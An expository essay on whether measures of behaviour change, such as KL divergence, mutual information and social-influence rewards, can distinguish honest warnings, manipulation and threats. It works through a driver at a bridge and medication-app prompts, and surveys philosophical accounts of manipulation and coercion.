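# Whether a measure of behaviour change can separate helping, manipulating and coercing

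## What it means to measure influence by behaviour

Behavioural measures of influence quantify how much one agent changes what another agent does. Researchers apply them to people, to simulated agents that learn by trial and error, and to language models that read one another's messages. They nearly always compare what the influenced agent does with the influence to what it would do without it, and report the difference. Whether the influence helped or wronged that agent is a separate question, and it is not obvious that the measured difference has any bearing on it.

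A driver can cross a river by a bridge or go round by a longer road, and she usually takes the bridge. In the first case, a man at the roadside truthfully tells her that the bridge deck cracked overnight. He has seen the crack and wants nothing from her. She takes the road. In the second case, the deck is sound, but the man tells her that his friends on the far side will smash her windscreen if she drives onto the bridge, and she again takes the road. He has no friends there and no plan to harm anyone, but he lives by the bridge and would like less traffic.

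Most people would say that the man helped her in one story and wronged her in the other. Suppose the two messages work equally well, so that the same share of drivers like her turn off after each. Could anyone tell, from a number computed from her behaviour alone, which man she had met?

The man is the *speaker* and the driver is the *listener*. The same terms apply when nobody talks, such as when one car edges another out of a lane. An agent's *action distribution* is the probability that it takes each action open to it in a situation. The *shift* is the change from the listener's action distribution without the influence to the one with it. A *shift-only measure* is any number computed only from those two distributions.

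### The size of the shift

Before the message, the driver takes the bridge with probability 0.8 and the road with probability 0.2. After the message, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. In other words, out of a hundred such drivers, eighty take the bridge without the message and ten take it after hearing the message.

The simplest measure is the total variation distance. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026), a paper on the statistics of probability distributions, gives the standard formula, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability.

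TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

For the driver this distance is 0.7, which means that at least seventy drivers in a hundred must have changed route. Relabelling the actions does not change the distance. Swapping the names "bridge" and "road" throughout still gives 0.7, whichever of the two is dangerous.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the same change by surprise. Imagine an observer who still expects the driver's old habits and watches her new ones. The divergence is the extra surprise, in bits, that this observer meets on average:

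D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

Here P is the distribution after the message and Q the one before it.

| Action | Before | After | Contribution to KL divergence | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) = −0.30 | 0.7 |
| Longer road | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) = 1.95 | 0.7 |
| Result | | | 1.65 bits | half of 1.4, or 0.7 |

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so anyone who quotes one has to state the order. Here, the divergence of the "before" distribution from the "after" distribution is 1.97 bits.

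Both of these numbers describe a single message. Mutual information describes a practice of sending messages, and so it needs one more input, namely how often the speaker speaks. Say that the man tosses a coin each morning and speaks only on heads. Mutual information is then the number of bits that someone learns, on average, about the driver's route by finding out whether he spoke. The calculation runs through entropy, which *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains as how surprising a random event is on average:

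H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M)

Across all mornings, the driver takes the bridge with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, so the entropy of her choice is 0.993 bits. The entropy is 0.469 bits on mornings with a message and 0.722 bits on silent mornings, an average of 0.595 bits. The mutual information is the difference between 0.993 and 0.595, about 0.40 bits.

This figure depends heavily on the coin. If the man spoke on only one morning in a hundred, the mutual information would drop to about 0.016 bits, although each message would move the driver as far as before. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), a study of communication between simulated agents, points out that mutual information weights each message by how often the speaker sends it, so a rare but powerful message can add almost nothing to the total. It proposes testing every possible message equally often,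 regardless of how often the speaker sends it.

### A causal measure

The coin toss in that example ensured that only the message linked the man's speaking to the driver's choice. Real speakers do not decide by coin toss, so something else can link the two. Suppose the man tends to speak on foggy mornings, and the driver avoids the bridge in fog anyway. His speaking and her route would then share mutual information even if she could not hear him.

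Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found a related problem in experiments. They trained pairs of agents on small games with a message channel and measured the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next move. In games with two moves per player, this was 0.202. When they scrambled the channel so that the receiving agent saw only a random symbol, it was 0.198. The messages still correlated with the sender's moves, but they were not influencing the receiver. Pooling data across games can also hide influence. Lowe and colleagues describe a listener who acts on every message but whose best reply differs from game to game, so that the mutual information between message and reply is zero when all the games are combined.

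A researcher can solve this problem by intervening, which here means holding the morning fixed and changing only the message. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) describes one way to make mutual information causal, which is to replace conditioning with intervening throughout its definition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes the same distinction, with mutual information for agents that a researcher can only observe and causal information flow for agents on which the researcher can intervene. An advantage of information flow is that it covers influence an agent could have had as well as influence that actually occurred.

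Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a causal measure that much later work on learning agents takes as its point of comparison. Their agents learned from numerical rewards, and each influencing agent received a bonus for its effect on the others. To compute the bonus, take the listener's action distribution given what the speaker actually did. Then work out what the listener would have done had the speaker acted otherwise, for each alternative, and average the results in proportion to how likely the speaker was to choose each one. The bonus is the KL divergence of the actual distribution from that average. For a message m in situation s,

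influence(m) = D( P(a | m, s) ‖ P̄(a | s) )

P̄(a | s) = Σ P(m′ | s) P(a | m′, s)

where the sum runs over everything the speaker might have done, m itself included. With several listeners, the speaker collects the total.

For the coin-tossing man, the average P̄ is 0.45 for the bridge and 0.55 for the road. Speaking scores 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.45) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.55), or 0.42 bits. Silence scores 0.37, because he might have spoken and the driver would then have gone the other way. The mean of the two is 0.40 bits, which is again the mutual information. Jaques and colleagues prove that the bonus equals the mutual information in expectation. The score for speaking is far below 1.65 because half the weight in the average comes from mornings when he speaks. For the man who speaks one morning in a hundred, the score for speaking is 1.61.

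The measure is causal because Jaques and colleagues change only the speaker's action, holding fixed what the listener can see and the listener's internal memory. Fog can no longer create the appearance of influence, because the measure compares two messages on the same foggy morning. Jaques and colleagues also tried alternatives to KL divergence for comparing the distributions and found the bonus robust to the choice. KL divergence does have some independent support. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Janzing and colleagues started from intuitive requirements for any measure of causal influence and concluded that KL divergence was suitable.

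The formula uses only the listener's action probabilities under each possible message and the speaker's probabilities of sending each message. It is a shift-only measure, with the average P̄ standing in for behaviour without the influence, and the speaker's habits matter only through that average. The formula has no term for truth, because it holds the situation s fixed and never compares the message with it, even though s might include the state of the bridge. It has no term for motive either, since the man's reason for speaking could change completely without altering any of the probabilities. Jaques and colleagues add the bonus to whatever reward the speaker earns from its environment, but the listener's own reward plays no part in the bonus. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes the scheme as rewarding an agent's causal effect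 on others whether or not the effect benefits the agent or its targets.

A measure called "influence" can depend on more than behaviour. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) define an agent's influence through the gap between its teammates' expected performance and their targets, and they reward actions that close the gap. This measure depends on the teammates' rewards, so it could give two identical shifts in behaviour different scores.

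### Helping, manipulating and coercing

In ordinary speech, helping someone by influencing them means leaving them better placed to get what they have reason to want, typically by telling them something true or giving them an option they lacked. Manipulation is influence, short of coercion, that works by trickery, pressure or interference with the listener's response to reasons; accounts differ on which. Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make the alternative worse for them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction: rational persuasion offers facts and evidence that the person can scrutinise, manipulation bypasses or degrades their capacity to reason, and coercion forcibly restricts their choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts more weight on awareness, and describes manipulation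 as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Some influence fits none of these categories. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle, dressing up for a job interview, which is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and does not seem to be manipulation. The definitions all depend on reasons, awareness and alternatives, and none of them sets an amount by which the listener's behaviour has to change.

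### Sizing, classifying and rewarding

Whether these omissions matter depends on what the measure is used for. Measures that record only the shift in behaviour work well for estimating how much a message mattered, and researchers now use them routinely on language models. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) deletes one model's contribution from another model's prompt and computes a symmetric variant of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. The paper describes the result as sensitivity to the prompt rather than adoption of the other model's view. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use a cruder yes-or-no measure. They count a piece of information as influential if a model gives the answer it points to when the information is present, but gives that answer at most once in four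 tries when it is missing. They test only whether the information changed the answer, not whether the answer is correct, which suits their purpose of checking whether models admit what they relied on.

To classify an influence by kind, researchers tend to use more than the change in behaviour. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) study language models that debate and revise their answers. A revision may be a correction or mere deference to a confident peer, and they point out that both get the same accuracy score when the peer is right. They therefore built a set of questions on which the direction and context of a change give some clue to its kind. Akbulut and colleagues take two separate measurements. The first is how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved, which they call persuasive efficacy because honest and manipulative tactics may both have contributed.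 The second is how often the AI system used manipulative tactics, which required examining the system's messages. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and does not include the size of the change.

It is easy to move from measuring the size of an influence to classifying it without noticing. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses KL divergence to find which of an agent's neighbours matter most to its decisions, which is a question of size, but then takes a large value to imply "a large potential threat" from the interaction. That may be true in some settings, but in the driver's case a large value is equally good evidence of a public-spirited neighbour.

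The third job is to serve as a reward or a penalty, and a designer who uses a measure this way takes a moral position, perhaps without meaning to. Rewarding an agent for influence treats influence as good in itself. Jaques and colleagues hoped that it would lead to coordination, while granting that one agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way. Penalising influence treats it as bad in itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worry about systems that make users easier to please by changing what they like. They measure preferences rather than actions. They estimate how a user's tastes would have drifted under a recommender that picked items at random, treat that drift as safe, and penalise a recommender for pulling the user away from it. They concede that no list of safe shifts is likely to be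 complete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless recommenders. A penalty on the driver's change of route would have the same fault more clearly, because it would penalise the man who reported the crack exactly as much as the man who invented the friends.

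## Pairs of cases with the same effect and different moral character

The man who reported the crack and the man who invented the friends differ in honesty, in motive and in where the danger comes from. Changing these one at a time, while keeping the driver's behaviour the same, helps to show which difference makes one man a helper and the other a wrongdoer.

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power over someone as the ability to get her to do something she would not otherwise do. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that this definition covers physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion alike, despite the large moral differences between them. In Dahl's sense, the man at the roadside has the same power over the driver in every version of the story below.

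### Four messages at the bridge

Each of the four messages in the table raises the driver's chance of taking the longer road from 0.2 to 0.9. She has never met the man, and she cannot see the deck from where she stops.

| | The man means what he says | The man does not mean it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger does not come from him | True warning: "The deck cracked overnight." He has seen the crack. | False warning: "The deck cracked overnight." He knows that the deck is sound. |
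| The danger comes from him | Sincere threat: "Drive onto that bridge and I'll smash your windscreen." He will. | Bluff threat: the same words. If she drove on, he would go home. |

The case of the invented friends is missing because it is unclear how to classify it. The man is bluffing if the driver thinks the friends act on his orders, but giving a false warning if she thinks he is passing on news about people he cannot control. The case of a man who mistakes a shadow for a crack is also missing. His warning is false but sincere, so he is careless at worst.

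The driver hears the same words from the same man in both warnings, but the state of the deck and his knowledge of it differ. The moral difference comes from the deceit. In the dishonest case, he deceives her to get the traffic he prefers, and she drives further needlessly.

The two threats differ only in whether the man plans to carry them out. Hardly anyone would say the sincere threat is better than the bluff, as it would be if honesty counted here as it does with warnings. The man who means it is at least as bad as the bluffer, and he is also willing to break the glass. Honesty does not count in a man's favour when he is the source of the danger, although it separates a helper from a liar when the danger comes from elsewhere.

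The most instructive comparison is between the false warning and the bluff. In each case, a man who wants less traffic lies to the driver without intending her any harm, and she loses twenty minutes. If deceit were the only wrong, the two acts would be equally bad.

### What a bluff adds to a lie

In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, the philosopher Scott Anderson argues that acts with the same effect are not always equally bad. He starts with honest warnings. Suppose one man plans to beat up another if, and only if, the other does a particular thing. A bystander learns of the plan and tells the intended victim, who is now under heavy pressure not to do it. The bystander has not wronged him, and may have done him a great favour, because the danger existed before the warning. Putting someone under pressure is therefore not wrong in itself.

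In the next case the bystander lies, and Anderson varies the content of the lie while the pressure stays the same. The bystander might invent a thug, a natural disaster, or somebody who will pay the listener to stay away. None of these lies is clearly worse than the others. By contrast, a threat of serious injury is worse than a threat of minor injury, even when both are bluffs. Anderson compares this difference between lies and threats to the difference between theft by fraud and theft by robbery. He adds that someone who falsely says a third party is about to attack you may have committed no crime against you, while someone who falsely but credibly threatens to attack you himself may have committed an assault.

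A wicked intention can't explain why all threats are wrong, because a bluffer has none. Anderson doubts that it explains why even sincere threats are wrong, since a person who plans a wrong for later can still change his mind, and announcing the plan may help his victim escape it. Fear doesn't explain why threats are wrong either, because a listener who can easily comply may have no reason to be afraid. Nor does selfishness, since people sometimes make threats for the good of the person they threaten.

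Anderson's own explanation is power, which he reaches by asking what must be true for a threat to be credible. Either people commonly do the sort of thing threatened and the speaker resembles them, or he gives some sign that he can do it. The listener cannot easily avoid the harm, disable the speaker or retaliate. If the threat is conditional, she has some reason to think that complying will spare her. Finally, people do not make such threats idly, or if they do, the speaker can distinguish his from the idle ones. Where these conditions hold, the speaker has power over the listener, and he uses it by threatening her. He need not have created that power himself. A mugger rarely has to prove that he is serious, because other muggers have already done so. Anderson concludes that a false warning changes what the listener knows or believes, while a threat also changes what she is practically able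 to do.

That last claim is open to doubt if the man is bluffing. If the driver had called his bluff, nothing would have happened to her, just as nothing would have happened on the sound deck, so her real options were the same in both cases. The best defence of Anderson rests on the driver's situation rather than the man's plans. She is alone in a slow car, men at roadsides do sometimes smash windscreens, and she could not stop this one if he chose to. He exploits these facts, which are true whether or not he is bluffing.

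But suppose that he is shouting through a loudhailer from a cliff, and she does not realise that he cannot climb down. He has no power to hurt her, and his bluff looks much more like a false warning. Anderson could say that the man still relies on the reputation of people who carry out such threats. But a liar relies on something similar, because a false warning, as Anderson notes, convinces people only if they already believe in such dangers or trust the speaker. Anderson's explanation is therefore strongest for bluffs by people who could do what they say.

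### Whether the threatened act explains the wrong

A simpler theory is that threatening is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. It is wrong to smash a stranger's windscreen, so it is wrong to threaten to. Anderson attributes this idea to Mitchell Berman, who uses it to distinguish improper from ordinary pressure. An employer may tell a worker that he will fire her if she keeps arriving late, because he would have the right to do so. Alan Wertheimer's theory of coercion rests on a similar idea, comparing what the speaker proposes with what the listener has a right to.

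The theory sorts the messages at the bridge correctly, since both threats are threats to do something wrong and neither warning is. Anderson objects that it does not explain the result. Picking someone's pocket and spying on someone through a bedroom window are both wrong, but a threat to do either is weak because the victim can prevent it, for example by moving her wallet. Threatening to make a threat is weaker still. Picking a pocket and beating someone up are both serious wrongs, but threatening a beating is far worse than threatening a theft that the victim can now prevent.

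A defender of Berman could reply that these are failed threats and that the principle concerns only credible ones. Anderson grants that any of his examples could become credible with enough contrivance, but argues that the added details would then explain the wrong. If the pickpocket's announcement were frightening because, for instance, he had four friends with him and the street was empty, those same facts would make it wrong.

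Anderson has more trouble with promises. Suppose a friend has promised to help you move house and then, the evening before, threatens not to come unless you lend him money. He has no means of forcing you, and the threat seems wrong simply because it would be wrong to break the promise. Anderson answers that someone who makes such a threat has shown that he does not feel bound by the promise, so he may have broken it already. Anderson also denies that every such threat is wrong. When circumstances change, businesses sometimes reopen signed contracts under an implied threat to break them, and the other side can refuse, wait and seek redress. Anderson might have done better to argue that the example supports his own view, because you stopped looking for other help once your friend had promised, and that gave your friend a power over you that he did not have before.

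The two theories disagree about threats to do what is permissible. On the theory that the wrong of a threat comes only from the threatened act, an official who threatens a thief with a lawful prison sentence has nothing to justify. Anderson holds that any threat backed by this kind of power needs a justification, which the state can often give. He thinks this may also explain why blackmail can be wrong even when the blackmailer threatens only what he is entitled to do.

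### How listeners tell a warning from a threat

Psychologists have studied the same division in ordinary conditional sentences. "If you're late again, I'll fire you" is a threat, and "if you travel to Thailand, beware of pickpockets" is a warning. Promises and tips are their pleasant counterparts. Haigh, Wood and colleagues (2011) describe a procedure for sorting the four, which López-Rousseau and Ketelaar proposed in 2006. The first step is to check whether the speaker controls the outcome. If so, the sentence is an inducement (a promise or a threat), and if not, it is advice (a tip or a warning). A further cue then separates promises from threats and tips from warnings.

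Verbrugge, Dieussaert and colleagues (2004), in *Promise is Debt, Threat Another Matter*, likewise report high speaker control for both promises and threats, and say that the two appear to differ only in whether the outcome is good or bad. Wood, Haigh and Stewart (2016) give the example of a parent who offers a child extra pocket money for washing the car. The parent must be able to hand over the money, just as a parent who threatens to ground a child must be able to do so.

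Readers seem to notice quickly whether a speaker controls the outcome being described. In *Conditional advice and inducements*, Haigh, Stewart and colleagues (2011) ran two experiments in which people read short texts at their own pace, so that a slowdown showed where something had jarred. In the first, the text contained either a promise, where the speaker controls the outcome, or a tip, where the speaker does not, and later called it by the other name. Readers slowed almost at once. In the second, the later passage confused a promise with a threat, both of which the speaker controls, and readers slowed only after a delay. The experiments measured reading speed rather than moral judgement, and they compared promises with tips, not threats with warnings, but they suggest that people track who controls the outcome as they read.

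People also separate the truth of such a sentence from its power to change behaviour. They judge how true "if you take the bridge, I'll smash your windscreen" is by how likely the man is to smash it if the driver takes the bridge, but they judge how well the threat will work by how likely he is to smash it if she doesn't. If he will smash it whichever way she goes, the threat gives her no reason to give up the short route across the bridge.

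Speaker control corresponds to the rows of the table above. A driver who hears the man's words can usually tell whether he is warning or threatening her. She cannot tell whether he has really seen a crack, or whether he would throw the stone, so she does not know which column applies. The listener can therefore recognise only part of the moral difference at the time.

### A reminder, a guilt trip and a false deadline

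At the bridge, the messages left the driver unequally well off, because only the true warning saved her from a cracked deck. A case about medicine removes that difference. A man takes a blood pressure tablet every evening and records it in an app on his phone. On evenings without a prompt, he opens the app by nine o'clock with probability 0.5. The app's designer has written three prompts, and each of them raises the figure to 0.8:

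- The reminder reads "Your evening tablet is due."
- The guilt prompt reads "Your family is counting on you. Don't let them down again."
- The false deadline reads "Two minutes left to take tonight's tablet!", although any time before bed would do.

Whenever he opens the app he also takes the tablet, and it does him the same good. Most people will feel that the reminder is unobjectionable and that the other two are a little shabby. The benefit does not determine whether the influence is acceptable. Anne Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a stubborn heart patient who refuses his medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, even though the medicine greatly lowers his risk of another heart attack.

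Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation shabby. One popular answer is that it is hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defined it in 2019 as influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. The false deadline fits this definition, because it works only while the patient does not know that the designer made it up. But the guilt prompt can work even when he sees exactly what it is for. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about nagging and peer pressure, which are obvious to the people subjected to them. Some theorists say instead that the manipulator hides her intention, but the intention behind a medicine prompt is not hidden.

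#### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that to manipulate people is to lead them astray. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three psychological levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person dwells on should be relevant. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he himself considers ideal. Noggle models this on lying, since a liar asserts what he himself believes to be false.

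By this test the false deadline is manipulation, because the designer knows that the belief she is creating is false. Whether the guilt prompt is manipulation depends on what she thinks of the guilt. If she thinks that a man who skips his tablets while his family worries ought to feel bad, she is appealing to his conscience. If she thinks that the guilt is excessive and sends the prompt because it works, she is manipulating him. Two designers who send him the same prompt, with the same effect, can therefore form a matched pair if only one of them thinks the guilt is warranted.

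Noggle accepts that the same activity can be counsel or manipulation, depending on which way the speaker means to move the listener. He also accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. He concedes that manipulation will be hard to detect. To know whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, an observer needs to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what he expects his own words to do. Other theorists use an objective standard instead of the speaker's opinion, so they ask whether the patient's guilt really is out of proportion.

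Barnhill builds her theory on Noggle's and tests it with her own matched pairs. In one pair, a father makes his daughter Janice feel guilty until she gives in. In the first case, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, when what really bothers him is the cost. In the second, she has embezzled money, and he repeatedly tells her that it was wrong and that she should return it. Barnhill counts only the holiday case as manipulation, because the father himself thinks the guilt he causes there is unwarranted. In another pair, a house seller and a bakery both use the smell of fresh cookies to attract buyers. The smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie. These pairs are less closely matched than the bridge cases, since the person influenced ends up doing something different in each case.

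Barnhill also amends the theory to require that the attempt succeed, and that the listener fall short in a way that is typically against the listener's interests or is likely to be on this occasion. She excludes plain lies and intimidation, which she treats as separate wrongs, and admits that this may look ad hoc. The false deadline would then count as a lie rather than manipulation, but it would be no less wrong.

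#### Pressure and mistakes

A rival view is that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave an early example in 1986. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug, and the patient, who is intimidated but not convinced, takes it. The app's guilt prompt applies very similar pressure. The false deadline also applies pressure, but it attaches no real penalty to refusing. This is not a serious objection to the view, because most writers who hold it claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. They still have to explain why pressure and trickery should both be called manipulation.

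Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) proposes that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Someone who falls for a trick has a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, while someone who gives in to pressure makes an akratic choice, one against his own better judgement. The theory has difficulty with the patient because he already thinks he should take the tablet. When he opens the app to stop feeling bad, he is following his better judgement, so the guilt prompt is manipulation only if the guilt itself is misplaced. He would be acting against his better judgement if he had sensibly decided to take the tablet after dinner but opened the app at the table to stop the nagging.

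Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, handles this example better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The patient's reason for taking the tablet is his blood pressure. Under the false deadline he takes it because of a time limit that doesn't exist, and under the guilt prompt perhaps only to relieve his guilt. The encyclopedia objects that philosophers recognise many kinds of reason, and that nobody can assess such a theory until its defenders say which kind they mean. This matters for the guilt prompt, because his family's worry might be a good reason to take the tablet. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on making AI systems safe,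 raises a related difficulty: people's goals are open to influence, so it is hard to find a principled line between changing them by counsel and changing them by manipulation.

#### Carelessness and family resemblance

Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, thinks that most of these theories concentrate on the wrong thing, and that manipulation depends on what the manipulator fails to care about. He proposes two conditions for influencing someone properly. The method must reveal reasons to the listener, and the speaker must have chosen it because it does, so that she would have picked another method if it did not. He counts anyone who breaks either condition as manipulating. The false deadline breaks the first, because there is no deadline to reveal.

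Surprisingly, even the designer who sends the reminder can break the second condition. Suppose she tried all three prompts on thousands of patients and kept the reminder only because it produced the most openings. She would have sent the guilt prompt if it had won by one per cent. Her reminder is true and useful, but she did not choose it for either reason. A designer who chooses messages only by the size of the shift is careless in Klenk's sense. He accepts this kind of result and gives the example of a politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. The result is harder to accept for the reminder because, although the designer may deserve criticism for her indifference, the patient learned that his tablet was due and has little to complain about.

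Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. His 2025 book, as the encyclopedia describes it, treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them essential. They include getting into someone's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cluster. The guilt prompt has some of these features, the false deadline has others, and the reminder has hardly any, with no sharp boundary between the three cases.

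Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of it. He adds that people need manipulation to get along, because it eases awkwardness and helps them cooperate where rational argument would fail. If he is right, someone who objects to the guilt prompt has to say what is wrong with this particular prompt, beyond showing that it is manipulative. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for the journal's September 2026 issue, so the argument is still going on.

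| Account | What decides the matter | Reminder | Guilt prompt | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | Process: whether the patient can notice it | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery (1996) | Speaker: what she thinks he should believe and feel | No | If she thinks the guilt excessive | Yes |
| Pressure | Process: what refusing costs him | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Mistake (2025) | Listener: whether he ends up with a faulty attitude or choice | No | If the guilt is misplaced | Yes |
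| Interference with reasons | Speaker and process: whether she means to make him fall short | No | If guilt displaces his real reasons | Yes |
| Negligence | Speaker: why she chose the method | If she chose it only because it works | If she chose it only because it works | Yes |
| Cluster | Speaker, process and listener, by degrees | Hardly | To some extent | To some extent |

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards Noggle's theory, which starts from the speaker, as the most significant of these accounts. It is also among the least convenient for measuring manipulation, because whether an influence counts as manipulative depends on the designer's opinion. The objective version of the trickery account is easier to use, since an observer could in principle examine the patient's beliefs and feelings without knowing anything about the designer.

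### Whether matched cases can carry the argument

Philosophers have long used matched cases, and the method has critics. James Rachels gave the best-known example in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same to his own cousin, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and stands by while he drowns. Rachels held everything else constant, found the two men equally bad, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

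Shelly Kagan objected in 1988 that this conclusion assumes that moral factors add up, with each factor having the same weight wherever it appears. A factor could instead matter a great deal in one setting and not at all in another, in which case a single pair would show only how much it matters in that pair. The bridge case supports his objection, because the man's sincerity makes a large moral difference to a warning but earns him no credit for a threat.

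Rachels needed his pair to support a general claim, that a certain factor never matters in itself. The argument about measuring influence needs only one pair, because if two cases have the same shift and only one is a wrong, the shift does not determine whether an influence wrongs anyone. Kagan's objection would count against a stronger claim, such as that power over the listener always makes an influence worse by the same amount.

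The verdicts on such cases may also be unreliable. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) observe in *Online manipulation* that most philosophical work on manipulation tests definitions against imagined cases, and that the intuitions involved may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies. Surveys of the public might help, unless manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to apply. Jongepier and Klenk also take seriously the possibility that no single feature is common to all cases of manipulation.

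This worry is more serious for the app than for the bridge. Reasonable people disagree about whether the guilt prompt is manipulative, and if Cohen is right they may also disagree about whether that matters. The bridge cases can be judged without a theory of manipulation. A man who truthfully reports a cracked bridge does not wrong the driver, but a man who threatens to smash her windscreen so that he can have a quiet street does.

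Some of these pairs match exactly without any adjustment, which addresses the reasonable doubt that real cases ever do. The driver hears the true and false warnings as the same words in the same voice, and she cannot see the deck, so she cannot respond to them differently. The same is true of the sincere threat and the bluff, if the bluffer is a good actor, and of the guilt prompt sent by two designers.

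A warning and a threat have to be adjusted to have the same effect. If a threat to smash the windscreen turns back more drivers than a warning about the crack, and a threat to splash the car with mud turns back fewer, then a threat of some intermediate harm should turn back about as many. The point holds even if no one finds that threat on an actual road.

A large shift in behaviour may be weak evidence that the speaker controls the outcome, but it does not show that he has done wrong. Haigh and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Ohm and Thompson for the view that a promise implies a stronger causal link than a tip and is therefore likely to induce the action more strongly. If threats and warnings differ in the same way, threats will produce larger shifts on average. But a speaker who offers the driver ten pounds to take the longer road also controls the outcome, and he does her no wrong.

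## Why a measure of the shift alone must score both cases alike

The honest warning and the threat at the bridge both cut the driver's chance of taking the bridge from 0.8 to 0.1. Even if a researcher knows these probabilities exactly, no formula based on them alone can give the warning and the threat different values, because its inputs are the same in both cases.

### The proof and its reach

Write a shift-only measure as f(P, Q), where P is the listener's action distribution with the influence and Q the one without it. Take any matched pair and number its cases 1 and 2. The two cases have the same shift, so P₁ = P₂ and Q₁ = Q₂. A function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, and therefore

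f(P₁, Q₁) = f(P₂, Q₂)

The proof holds for any function f of P and Q, including the total variation distance, which is 0.7 for both men, and the KL divergence, which is 1.65 bits for both. It also covers learned scores. If a researcher trained a neural network on thousands of shifts that people had labelled "helpful" or "wrongful", the network would still compute some function of P and Q, so it would give both men the same score. If the network added random noise to its score, both men would have the same chance of each score.

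Mutual information also depends on how often the speaker speaks, so the two men must speak equally often. Otherwise a talkative honest man would score higher than a man who seldom made threats, simply because he spoke more. The same condition applies to the bonus Jaques and colleagues gave their agents, and to a newer measure in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tracks how much more certain the other agents' choices become once one agent has acted. The paper shows that this quantity is also a mutual information between actions.

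The result does not apply to a measure that takes further input, such as the teammates' rewards that Fayad and Ibrahim used or the manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted. A measure that included the state of the deck could separate the true warning from the false one.

### Direction and danger

A measure of the shift alone can record its direction. For example, the fall in the probability of taking the bridge is positive for a driver who turns away from it and negative for a driver who turns towards it. The KL divergence and the total variation distance do not show the direction of the shift.

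Imagine a second driver, who usually prefers the longer road and takes the bridge with probability 0.2. A man who knows that the deck is cracked tells her that the road has flooded, and the probability rises to 0.9. Her KL divergence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) = 1.65 bits

These are the first driver's two terms in the opposite order, so the measure gives the same value to the man who kept a driver off a broken bridge and the man who sent a driver onto it.

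*Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces* (2026) gives the general reason. KL divergence and total variation are both f-divergences, and the value of any f-divergence depends only on how the ratio of new to old probability is distributed. For each driver, an action with an old probability of 0.8 became one-eighth as likely, and one with an old probability of 0.2 became four and a half times as likely. These ratios and old probabilities determine the value, regardless of which actions they belong to.

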